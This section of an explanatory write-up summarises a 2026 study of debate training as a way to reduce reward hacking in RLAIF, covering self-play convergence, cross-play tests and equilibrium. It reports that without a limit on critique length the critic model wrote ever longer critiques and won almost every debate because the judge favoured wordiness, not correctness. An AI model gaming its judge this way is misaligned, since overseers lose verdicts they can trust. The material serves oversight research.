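### A training run that settled down

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested for convergence more directly. A model in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash played both sides in debates about competition-style mathematics problems. Alice wrote a solution, and Bob wrote a critique of limited length. A weaker model with fixed weights then voted eight times on whether Alice's answer was correct. Alice's reward was the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's was the rest. Averaging eight votes removes seven eighths of the variance due to the judge's randomness, so the reward was less noisy than one based on a single vote.

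A steady win rate in self-play doesn't show that learning has stopped, because both sides may be improving at the same pace. Kenton and colleagues therefore matched saved versions of each debater against opponents saved 5% of the training run earlier and later. One debater, Bob, improved for roughly the first 25% of training, and the other, Alice, for about 40%. After that, win rates between versions were fairly stable, with no clear cycling. Accuracy on new problems levelled off at about the time Alice stopped improving.

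This supports a local equilibrium, but it's weak evidence for a global one. Both players came from the same training run, so the test couldn't reveal a weakness that neither had discovered. Cross-play can also hide small cycles. When play cycled in the earlier simultaneous bridge debate, the gap stayed above 0.06, yet Alice's win rate would be between 48.5% and 51.5% in a match between any two versions from the first lap. Kenton and colleagues report progress as a percentage of training steps, so their result doesn't give an episode count either.

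Their preliminary experiments suggest that Bob needs to keep learning, since debates with a frozen critic did no better than training Alice against the judge alone. Arcadia Alignment, by contrast, found that a fixed critic was usually enough. One possible reason for the difference is that full training selects much more strongly for arguments that exploit the critic's weaknesses than picking the best of ten or twenty samples does.

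Stable play depended on limiting the length of critiques. Without a limit, Bob's critiques grew much longer and he won on almost all problems, because the judge favoured wordy criticism. This could be an equilibrium. If long critiques win whatever Alice writes, neither debater can gain by changing strategy, so the gap is zero even though the verdicts no longer depend on the mathematics. Kenton and colleagues expect debate training to exploit the judge by default unless developers restrict the players. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this in their runs, but it also left Bob less room to explain subtle errors.

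In a final experiment, Kenton and colleagues froze Alice and trained Bob using the correct answers, to separate knowing the truth from convincing the judge of it. Bob learned reasonably well when rewarded for classifying Alice's solutions as right or wrong, but improved only slowly when rewarded for persuading the judge to reach the correct verdict. They suggest that the judge's verdicts may have been too noisy to learn from or too hard to change.
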